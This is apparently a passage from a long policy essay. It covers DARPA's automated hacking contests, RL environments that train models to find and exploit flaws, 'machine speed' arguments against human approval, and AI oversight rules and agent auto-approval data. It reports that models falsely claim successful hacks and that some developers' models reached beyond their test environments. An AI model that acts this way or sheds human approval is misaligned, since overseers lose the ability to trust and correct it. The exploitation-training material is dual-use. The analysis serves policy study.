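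Bugcrowd (2025) presented the purchase as a step towards "humans-in-the-loop, AI-powered security testing". Under its plan, Mayhem tests software automatically while customers are writing it, and human hackers attack the finished product. Nobody has to approve each of Mayhem's actions, so the phrase does not mean that the market reversed DARPA's rule against human involvement. Bugcrowd also makes its money from human hackers, so it was unlikely to advertise software that replaces them.

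### Training environments for model builders

By the time of the sale, Mayhem Security was also selling practice environments to companies that build large language models. They are for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and shifting its weights towards whatever scored well. In Brumley's environments, an attempt goes like this:

1. The model gets access to a sealed container holding a program with at least one confirmed flaw.
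2. It reads the code and runs tools inside the container.
3. It submits an input that it expects to make the program fail.
4. A grading program runs the input and checks what happens.
5. The developer's training software turns the result into a reward and adjusts the model's weights.

The grader matters because, as Brumley (2026) reports in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, models readily claim to have hacked something when they haven't. It also has to handle flaws its designer doesn't know about. Brumley says half the hand-made programs in the 2016 contest contained such flaws, although DARPA had spent about $60 million on the contest. If every crash earned the same reward, a model could keep finding the easiest flaw and ignore the rest.

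Brumley therefore combines recall, the share of a program's distinct flaws that the model finds, with precision, the share of its submissions that are valid. He describes multiplying them but doesn't give a full formula. If a program has four known flaws and a model submits ten inputs, eight of which are valid and together expose two of the flaws, its recall is 50 percent and its precision is 80 percent, so the product is 0.4. A model that submits one valid input for the easiest flaw has perfect precision but only 25 percent recall, so the product is 0.25.

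DARPA's ban on human help later proved relevant to training AI models. Like the 2016 contest, model training needs automatic scoring, because a person can't grade every attempt. Brumley, who says he also designed the scoring for the second contest, had spent years working on the kind of scoring system that training requires. He says the company's supply of environments comes from "a decade of DARPA work".

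The environments are also the most direct route from a DARPA contest into general-purpose models, because training in them changes a model's weights. Mayhem's ordinary product affects only the software of the companies that buy it, and the 2025 contest systems are programs built around other developers' models. If a developer trains its main model in the environments, all of its customers get the result, including banks with no connection to the contests.

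Much less is known about who buys the environments. Bugcrowd (2026) said in May that "leading LLM providers" were already using them but named none. Brumley says he supplies some partner companies with up to 10,000 a month. He names OpenAI and Anthropic only as evaluation partners for ExploitBench, which tests how far models can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic confirms that it worked with the benchmark's makers to evaluate its Mythos Preview model. A company can take part in a test without buying the environments, so this doesn't establish that either developer is a customer.

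The benchmark shows how capable the models have become. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) reports that Mythos, with occasional hints from people, gained full control in 21 of 41 cases involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two. In his talk, Brumley gave higher figures, 30 cases for Mythos and 68 percent for GPT-5.5, and nothing published explains the difference. No one outside the developers knows how much of this skill came from Bugcrowd's environments, and Brumley doesn't claim full credit for the models' progress.

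Developers can also get such training elsewhere. The company DeepSource is building environments in which models repair recently published flaws and a program that analyses code grades the repairs. Academic researchers have built an environment from hacking competitions, and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports that a model with 32 billion parameters trained on it solved 31.9 percent of test tasks at the first attempt, a record for open-weight models. Frontier developers could presumably build their own. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026) says Bugcrowd's product replaces years of engineering with a few weeks' work. If that's accurate, the spillover is the time developers save, which could be large for one that started late.

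The environments train models in skills that, as Bugcrowd describes them, range from detecting a flaw to exploiting it, taking control of the program and patching it. A developer that uses them to make a model better at defense may therefore also make it better at attacking. A more skilled model can still stop and ask before it acts, but whether it does depends on its other training and the software around it.

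### The 2025 finalists after the contest

DARPA's second contest had a plan for adoption from the start. The teams had to publish their systems, and DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered an additional $1.4 million for getting the technology into real software. That was less than 5 percent of the $30.5 million prize fund, and less than half of the $3 million that Trail of Bits won for second place (Trail of Bits, 2025).

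Many of the published systems were hard to use because they depended on the contest's computing setup. Team Atlanta's OSS-CRS project is meant to fix that by giving cyber reasoning systems a common interface. With it, a developer can run a system locally or in the cloud, cap its spending on language models, and combine several systems on the same software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, has taken OSS-CRS into its working group on AI security. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-place system, and runs a special interest group where the former competitors share what they have learned.

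Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, gives the teams' results since the contest:

| Team | Flaws found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | Maintainers confirmed 43 and had fixed 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | Maintainers confirmed 17 and had fixed 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22, including 12 in or around the Linux kernel | No figures given |

Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, had confirmed a little over two-thirds of the flaws from each of the first two teams. The rest may be waiting for an answer. These are useful results from systems that had to run without help a year or so earlier, but they don't suggest wide adoption, because the teams that built the systems found the flaws. Maintainers running the systems themselves would be a better sign of adoption.

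### Who checks the work

OpenSSF asked the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security work for open-source projects, to help with the flaws found during the contest. OSTIF chose a specialist company, Ada Logics, to reproduce each flaw before anyone told the maintainers. Ada Logics confirmed all 27 candidates, whereas DARPA had announced 18 real flaws at the awards.

Several of the 27 flaws still didn't matter. The Apache POI project, which reads Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect any type of exception when processing a document, so an input that causes one isn't a security flaw by the project's standards. Google's free fuzzing service had already found another of the flaws. The contest systems correctly identified program failures, but to tell whether a failure was a security flaw, someone had to know what each project had promised its users.

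Maintainers need this filter because low-quality reports already overwhelm them. An AI system can write a report in minutes, but an unpaid volunteer may need an afternoon to find out it's wrong. A maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each repair. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, said on OpenSSF's podcast that some of the suggested repairs were nearly identical to the ones maintainers eventually applied.

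Woeste values human checkers, but she has an interest in them because her employer, OSTIF, supplies them. Team Atlanta had no such interest when it found that many AI repairs pass every automatic test and are still wrong. OpenSSF cites that result as the reason to keep a person in the loop. Machines may still take over some of the checking. Woeste suggests that the systems compare their findings with a project's documentation before reporting them, and says open-source developers are already building agents to do this.

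### The frontier developers' own systems

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied models for the 2025 contest, and all three soon had security agents of their own:

| System | What it does | Who approved repairs at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Google's CodeMender (October 2025) | Traces a flaw to its cause, then writes and tests a repair | Google's researchers, before sending it to a project |
| OpenAI's Aardvark (October 2025), later renamed Codex Security | Watches code changes, tries to trigger suspected flaws in a sealed environment and drafts repairs | The customer's developers |
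| Anthropic's Claude Code Security (February 2026) | Scans a whole project, rechecks its own findings and suggests repairs | The customer's developers |

All three search for flaws without supervision but wait for a person before a repair goes in. Mayhem's business had settled on much the same division of work years earlier. Anthropic released its strongest security model, Mythos Preview, to outsiders more slowly, giving selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. The security company Rapid7 joined when Anthropic widened the project, and *Rapid7 Gains Access To Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Woolwine, 2026) describes using the model in defensive work "led by experienced security practitioners".

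Google is the best-documented example of a company that benefited from DARPA's contest, which gave it a good target for a project already under way. During the 2024 semifinal, Team Atlanta's system found a flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones. Carney recalls that Google's security researchers and DeepMind then wrote that this discovery had inspired them. They had tried their own agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite and found a more serious flaw. Google had published an earlier version of that agent, called Naptime, in June 2024, two months before the semifinal.

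For OpenAI and Anthropic, the known influence runs mostly from their models to the contest teams. Like the contest systems, the two companies' agents try to prove a flaw before reporting it and test a repair before offering it. But security researchers worked that way long before 2016, and any engineer building such an agent would probably have arrived at the same method.

### Whether the market put the person back

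Mayhem showed that a machine could search for software flaws unattended, and Cloudflare and others paid for that. The search for flaws therefore partly fits a simple account of these ten years, in which DARPA took people out of software security and commerce brought them back.

The Pentagon's own units were among the early users who steered Mayhem away from repairing flaws and towards finding them, before the company had many commercial customers. DARPA also changed course with CHESS, a programme to build bug-finding software that asks people for help. Ruoyu Wang, whose team came third in the 2016 contest, was working on CHESS by 2020. He told Simonite that automated systems don't know when they are stuck and ought to consult a person at that point. The ban on human involvement was a contest rule, and the military didn't insist on it when it bought Mayhem, the winner.

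The market has not settled on keeping people in the repair process either. Brumley told Brett that he still wanted a system that finds a flaw, repairs it, tests the repair and installs it within about 30 seconds. In 2026 he told Infosecurity Magazine that models should "where safe, initiate fixes at scale", leaving developers to concentrate on the riskiest work. Bugcrowd's chief executive wants repairs to happen in close to real time. Both men have products to sell, but their customers will face a growing backlog of known, unrepaired flaws if AI finds flaws ten times faster and people approve repairs at the old speed.

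### What better models would have brought anyway

Of the contest systems, Mayhem is the most likely to owe its existence to DARPA. Brumley's group had published research on automatic attacks by about 2011, and a prominent figure in the industry spent months mocking it. DARPA then paid for a contest, and the prize money and a military contract supported the company through years when few other customers would have bought an unfinished tool. Without that support, a product like Mayhem would probably have come later, and perhaps from Google.

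The 2025 systems relied more on commercial models. Six of the seven finalists each solved between 7 and 16 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to language models. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, an older technique that steers the search towards chosen parts of a program, but it found nothing in the newly changed code that the other teams had missed. AI wrote more than 90 percent of the code for FuzzingBrain, the system with the longest list of flaws found since the contest. A small team with a good coding model could very likely have built something similar in 2026 without a contest.

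The market seems less likely to produce the arrangements around the systems. A company with a working repair agent has little reason to publish it, and even less to pay a third party to check the reports it sends free to volunteer maintainers. DARPA required publication and helped fund the checking. Because people check the systems' reports before maintainers receive them, the contest's clearest civilian legacy includes more human checking, even though the contest itself banned human help.

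The training environments could still matter more than all of this, because a single large customer that trained its model on them could spread their effect to hundreds of millions of users. Checking this would require a developer to disclose which environments it trained on and how much worse its model was at security work without them.

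## Machine speed as an argument in national AI policy

DARPA justified its first cyber contest partly by pointing to how slowly people repair software flaws. American officials have used similar reasoning about AI in general since at least 2021. The reasoning also applies to banks, hospitals and anyone else facing a fast opponent, so it could change how civilian organizations approve automated actions, even where no contract or shared model connects them to the military.

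Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Opponents will act at machine speed.
2. The slower side loses.
3. Human approval is what slows a side down.
4. So human approval must go.

Official strategies often assert the first two steps, but they rarely state the conclusion.

### From Boyd's loop to "Speed Wins"

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, gave the best-known account of why the slower side loses, in briefings he developed from the 1970s. He described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot sees an enemy turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a response and moves the controls. If the pilot needs three seconds for each loop and the enemy needs five, after 15 seconds the pilot has acted five times and the enemy three, so the enemy keeps responding to situations that have already changed. But Boyd put the most weight on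 orienting, which depends on experience and judgment, and a pilot who misreads the turn gains nothing by reacting to it quickly.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, applied similar reasoning to machines. Its *Final Report*, published in 2021, warns that defending without AI against opponents who operate "at machine speeds" is "an invitation to disaster". The commission says people without AI will be unable to keep up with missile attacks, drone swarms, cyberattacks or disinformation. But a missile may arrive in seconds, while a disinformation campaign may last for months. The remedy of using AI is also modest, because people can still approve what it does.

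Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its 15 members included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Because leaders of commercial technology companies helped write the military case for speed, it is hard to treat that case as a military idea that later spread to business.

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is built around decision advantage, which means deciding and acting sooner and better than an opponent. It lists five outcomes that make up this advantage, including "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains" and efficient office administration. It also calls for deploying new software in hours or days, and for managing the risks through continuous deployment and learning instead of "flawless forecasting".

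The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 applies the concern about speed to the whole economy. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) identifies "limited and slow adoption" as the main bottleneck, especially in large organisations and in sectors such as health care. The plan calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. It directs the Pentagon to list tasks for automation and to switch each one permanently to AI once the AI version works. It also acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Some of the slow adoption may therefore be sensible caution.

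The Department of War's January 2026 strategy goes furthest in arguing for speed. Under the heading "Speed Wins", it calls cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables" and tells officials to accept that the risks of slowness "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't estimate either risk, and it doesn't define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system's goals match what people intend, but an official could also take it to mean agreement between offices. The strategy also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it names testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

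Defense One counts this as the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years and notes that its 2023 predecessor also emphasised rapid adoption. The emphasis on speed has therefore continued through a change of president. The 2026 strategy differs in that it openly ranks slowness as a greater risk than misalignment and does not mention ethical use.

Some Chinese military writers make a similar case. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Each country can cite the other's plans as evidence that its opponents will act at machine speed.

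### How approval could disappear

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI rejects the conclusion that human approval must be abandoned. It wants a person to authorise the attack on a target or group of targets, after which software can complete the remaining steps. The commission calls it "neither realistic nor desirable" to make a person authorise every step of a lethal engagement, and fears that such a rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might do more damage to bystanders.

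How often a person should step in depends on the weapon's surroundings. A weapon that operates for a long time in a changing city may need authorisation more often than one underwater or in space. Where necessary, designers should include points at which the system waits until a person has reviewed its status and authorised its next actions.

The argument from machine speed rests on three premises: opponents are fast, the slower side loses, and human approval takes time. Even if all three are true, the argument has a gap, because a commander can approve some actions in advance, as an officer does by switching on a base's rocket defence.

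The January 2026 strategy could lead officers to spend less time reviewing plans, even though it doesn't tell commanders to stop approving the use of force. It orders the CDAO to set "operational cycle-time metrics" for all seven of the strategy's priority projects and report on them monthly. Suppose a planning agent takes two minutes to produce options and an officer takes 18 minutes to study them. Doubling the software's speed would save one minute, while halving the officer's reading time would save nine. A manager who has to show a shorter cycle every month therefore has a strong incentive to cut reading time, even if nobody has argued that officers read too carefully. The strategy also asks for measures of "mission impact", which might reveal that hurried reading leads to worse plans, but that effect is harder to measure than time.

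### Three kinds of speed

Policy texts use "speed" for at least three things:

| | Time scale | Opponent | Where people give approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engagement | Seconds or minutes | An incoming missile or drone | Before each shot, or when they switch the system on |
| Adoption of new models | Weeks or months | Another armed force that is buying AI | When they test a model and clear it for a network |
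| National AI development | Years | Another country's laboratories and industry | Mainly through budgets, permits and regulation |

The argument for machine speed is strongest in combat engagements. When a rocket will hit a base in ten seconds, people have no time to discuss a response, and improving the base's software the following month can't undo the hit.

An army that adopts a model late can usually catch up. If adoption takes 90 days instead of 30, the army uses an older model for 60 extra days. That matters a great deal if a war starts in those 60 days and the new model is much better, but very little otherwise. Rushing also carries risks. Suppose a new planning model would save a command 1,000 staff hours a month, and a month of testing has a 2 percent chance of catching a fault that would take 100,000 hours to fix. Testing then gives up 1,000 hours of savings but prevents an average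 of 2,000 hours of repairs. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, testing prevents an average of 500 hours of repairs, and the command should skip it. The risks of slowness may therefore outweigh the risks of a faulty model for a tool that summarises meetings but not for an agent that ranks targets, yet the Department of War's strategy applies the same ranking of these risks to both.

On national development, NSCAI warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. Its remedies included doubling federal funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, attracting foreign talent and making advanced chips at home. None of these depends on how often an agent asks for permission. Pauses for approval could matter if developers hand AI research itself to agents, because every pause would then slow the research. That claim needs evidence about how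 long the pauses take and which mistakes they prevent, and the flight time of a rocket is not relevant to either.

"Speed Wins" does not separate these meanings. In one paragraph it describes military AI as a race, calls for faster adoption and demands shorter operational cycles. The cycle-time measures apply to both Swarm Forge, which develops new ways of fighting with AI, and Enterprise Agents, which is for office work. Office tasks such as processing travel claims do not have to be completed faster than an enemy can act.

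### Objections and replies

Faster decisions can be worse, even in the defence of a base. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to question the computer's output. Supporters of automation reply that better software makes fewer such mistakes. NSCAI calls misidentified targets the leading cause of inadvertent engagements and expects AI to reduce them. That is a good argument for accurate target recognition, but accuracy would also help a crew that had a minute to think. The argument supports removing the crew's approval only if the software stays accurate when an enemy is trying to fool it.

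Fast systems may also start or widen a war by accident. NSCAI itself expects AI to leave less time for de-escalation and worries that machines or people will misread signals. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction, but a system built to respond within seconds would have left no time for that judgment.

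The usual argument against slowing down is that a country that does so alone puts itself at a disadvantage. NSCAI opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons partly because no one could verify it. But it wanted the United States, Russia and China to declare that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and it thought such declarations could help even without verification. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed that principle in November 2024, so both governments were willing to leave this decision to people despite the argument for speed.

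Much of the delay also occurs outside the approval of force, so letting weapons fire without permission would not shorten it. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) compares the strategy's 30-day deadline for new models with the three to six months or longer that the armed services routinely take to authorise software on their networks. Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, gives the example of software that the Air Force has certified to predict engine faults. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and would not have to look at the Air Force's results. The Army may need one authorisation for its office network and another for devices in the field. Courtney recommends a standing certification process shared by the services, because the Barrier Removal Board only deals with obstacles one at a time.

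Even within an engagement, many of the people involved are relaying information. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* describes target data travelling from a sensor "through a series of humans" to a weapon. Software can do much of that relaying while an officer still decides whether to fire. However, this objection weakens as automation spreads, because the officer's approval then makes up more of the remaining delay, as Branwen argued.

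### The civilian version in cybersecurity

Civilians are most likely to hear the same argument in cybersecurity. Since September 2026, attackers have increasingly used agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that direct AI agents to break into networks. Many of these frameworks started from security companies' tools for authorised tests. Zorz (2026) explains in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that an intruder can go from a first foothold to stealing data within minutes, which leaves no time for a purely human response. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a live system offline "can still take an hour".

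In late November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency urged tighter access controls and "advance authorization". The phrase suggests that managers should decide in advance what responders may shut down. Doing so would save the hour without removing human authority.

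The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided the most useful test of the argument in a statement on 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). It reports "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC as saying that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The attack frameworks were also noisy and so easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier.

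If good practice would stop nearly all the attacks, slow reactions usually aren't why defenders lose. Suppose a company leaves an old password in a public code repository. An agent may find it in minutes, where a person might have taken years. Deleting the password beforehand stops both the agent and the person, and the company can take a week to approve the deletion if it starts early enough. CISA's main advice is similarly ordinary, including installing updates, exposing fewer systems to the internet, giving users only the access they need and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely.

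Supporters of automatic defence can reply that many organisations have heard this advice for decades and still don't follow it, so automation might do the work they neglect. That is a reasonable argument for software that finds old passwords, but it is based on neglect and a shortage of staff, and the speed of the attack does little to strengthen it.

For attacks that get through, the NCSC's David Chismon doubts that defenders can automate as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasons. An attacking agent can clearly tell when a break-in works, while a defending agent may never learn whether it prevented anything. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad repair can cut off a company's own staff. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

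He doesn't rule out automation, though. The NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one employee's laptop affects one person, and a technician can reverse it in minutes. Shutting down a hospital's network could delay treatment for hundreds of patients. Software could reasonably disconnect the laptop at once but wait for a person's approval before shutting down the network. If the intruder has only reached the laptop, disconnecting it may also be enough to stop the theft.

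Criminals and foreign spies give civilian defenders their own reason to hurry, so military demand isn't needed to explain this debate. Chismon advises companies to start with low-risk uses such as summarising threat reports. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so one might expect different advice if security agencies were pushing civilians to give up human approval. The agency is more ambitious in its own work and is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

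The case for automatic defence may soon become stronger. On 1 December the NCSC issued a further warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. This warning doesn't conflict with the November statement, which described attacks that had already happened. But if attackers gain models that find unknown flaws, good practice will prevent fewer attacks, because no update exists for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

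The NCSC now advises organisations to install updates within hours. A person can still approve one urgent update in that time, but the number of updates is growing. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. At ten minutes each, reviewing a thousand repairs would take one engineer about four working weeks. Most organisations install such repairs in bundles and rely on the maker's checks, so the people who write and maintain the software will face the most pressure to drop human review.

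## Whether civilian AI now needs less human approval

Governments publish their rules on human oversight, and Anthropic has published data on how often people approve what its agents do. If military demand has reduced human approval in civilian life, these are good places to look for the reduction and the reasons people gave for it. The timing of each change matters too, because a stated reason may not be the real one. Outsiders may never find out about other changes, such as a software maintainer no longer reviewing repairs.

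### The European rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems the Act treats as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, override or reverse their output, and stop them safely. It doesn't require a person to approve each decision, an arrangement known in weapons policy as having a person "on the loop." The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

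The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

In 2026 the EU kept Article 14 but postponed it. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. The Commission marks the passages that this law changed, and it marks none in Article 14. The article now applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. A company that sells hiring software therefore has 16 more months before the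 Act requires it to provide a way to override the results.

The stated reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that companies were meant to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. This is plausible, since a company can't easily show that its oversight tools are good enough before the standard is written. The exception for police and border authorities is the part of Article 14 closest to military reasoning, but it isn't new.

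### The American budget office memos

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to manage the risks of AI. The Biden administration issued OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which excludes national security systems. Both memos set minimum practices for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, but the second is looser:

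| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions AI may not take without added human oversight | Agencies must identify them | Agencies must provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Fail-safe | Required where a person can't step in immediately | Required "when practicable" and consistent with existing practice |
| People's review of how the system is working | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
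| Human review for people who appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Usually available where rights are affected | Only in pilot programmes, when possible |
| Pilot programmes | No general exemption | Exempt if they are small, short and certified |

Suppose an agency uses AI to score applications for public housing. Under the 2024 memo, it had to work out whether the software could reject anyone without further human involvement. It also had to notify rejected applicants and, where practicable, let people choose a human assessor from the start. Under the 2025 memo, it must still test the software, train the staff who use it and offer appeals. But it has more freedom to decide what oversight is suitable, and the minimum practices no longer include letting people choose a human assessor.

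The second memo also gave agencies more time. The first memo's deadline was 1 December 2024, and the second gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they had put its practices in place. Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations.

OMB justified the 2025 memo mainly by the need to innovate, save taxpayers' money and "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions". It also cited President Trump's goal of "global AI dominance" and listed national security among the aims. OMB wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but it didn't argue that they had to drop human approval because an opponent was acting faster.

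Both memos allow AI to act without human approval when there is no time to get it. They give the same example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, and both still require agencies to decide who is accountable for it. This resembles the argument for automatic rocket defence, but OMB accepted it in 2024, under the president whose memo was stricter overall.

The timing also makes the Pentagon's recent purchases an unlikely cause. OMB issued the second memo three months before the July 2025 awards to frontier developers were announced and nine months before the Pentagon's "Speed Wins" strategy. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, which explains why agencies have oversight rules at all. The new president's preference for less regulation is probably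 enough to explain why the rules became looser, though the administration's wish to beat foreign rivals may have contributed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on the most capable models:

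1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

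The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It goes further on company governance than the commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, which included internal and external security testing before release. Neither agreement requires a person to approve an AI agent's actions.

*Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (The Hitavada, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies wanted to give the public and customers confidence "that the technology works in the way that we intend". The companies had reason to worry about that confidence because Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic before it, had recently disclosed that its models had reached beyond their test environments.

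The accord is also evidence against the idea that military priorities now guide civilian policy. In January the Pentagon told its officials that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Less than nine months later, the same administration asked developers to monitor alignment throughout training and use.

### How users stopped approving

Commercial practice has changed more than the rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each action by default, but users could permanently approve a type of command, click "don't ask again", or start the agent in a mode that skipped permission checks.

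Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to keep using it.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic concludes that these users still oversee the agent but have switched from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable, but an interruption can come too late to prevent damage, and it requires someone to be watching.

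The longest turns also grew. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth rather than jumping with each Anthropic model release, which suggests that it came not only from better models but also from users gaining trust and attempting bigger tasks.

Anthropic also studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' own agents requested through its programming interface. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex. If harder tasks are riskier, one would want more human involvement in them, but approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds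 of steps.

These figures are approximate because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the study provides much less evidence about hospitals or banks.

### When the default changed

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A separate AI classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. Claude goes back to asking for approval if it can't make progress and the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In October Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

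Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives fatigue as a main reason for the change. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, and by June a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. Anthropic found separately that people spend an average of 20 hours a week using Claude Code, so some face hundreds of prompts a day. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless.

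Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, each tester received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
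| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the rate to 89.6 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose mistake might delete a customer database. But real use showed a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

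Auto mode reduces oversight by users who used to read every prompt, since they now see far fewer, but it adds a check for those who had allowed every command. Users can switch back with a keyboard shortcut, and a company's administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some customers have moved human review to the end of the task. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the code changes in the morning. Late review works for code that nobody has installed yet, but it can't undo an email or a payment that an agent has already sent.

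Convenience and money give Anthropic enough reason to make this change. Users at businesses that adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more code changes, though keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. Agents that run for hours also tend to use more of Anthropic's paid service.

### Moves towards more control

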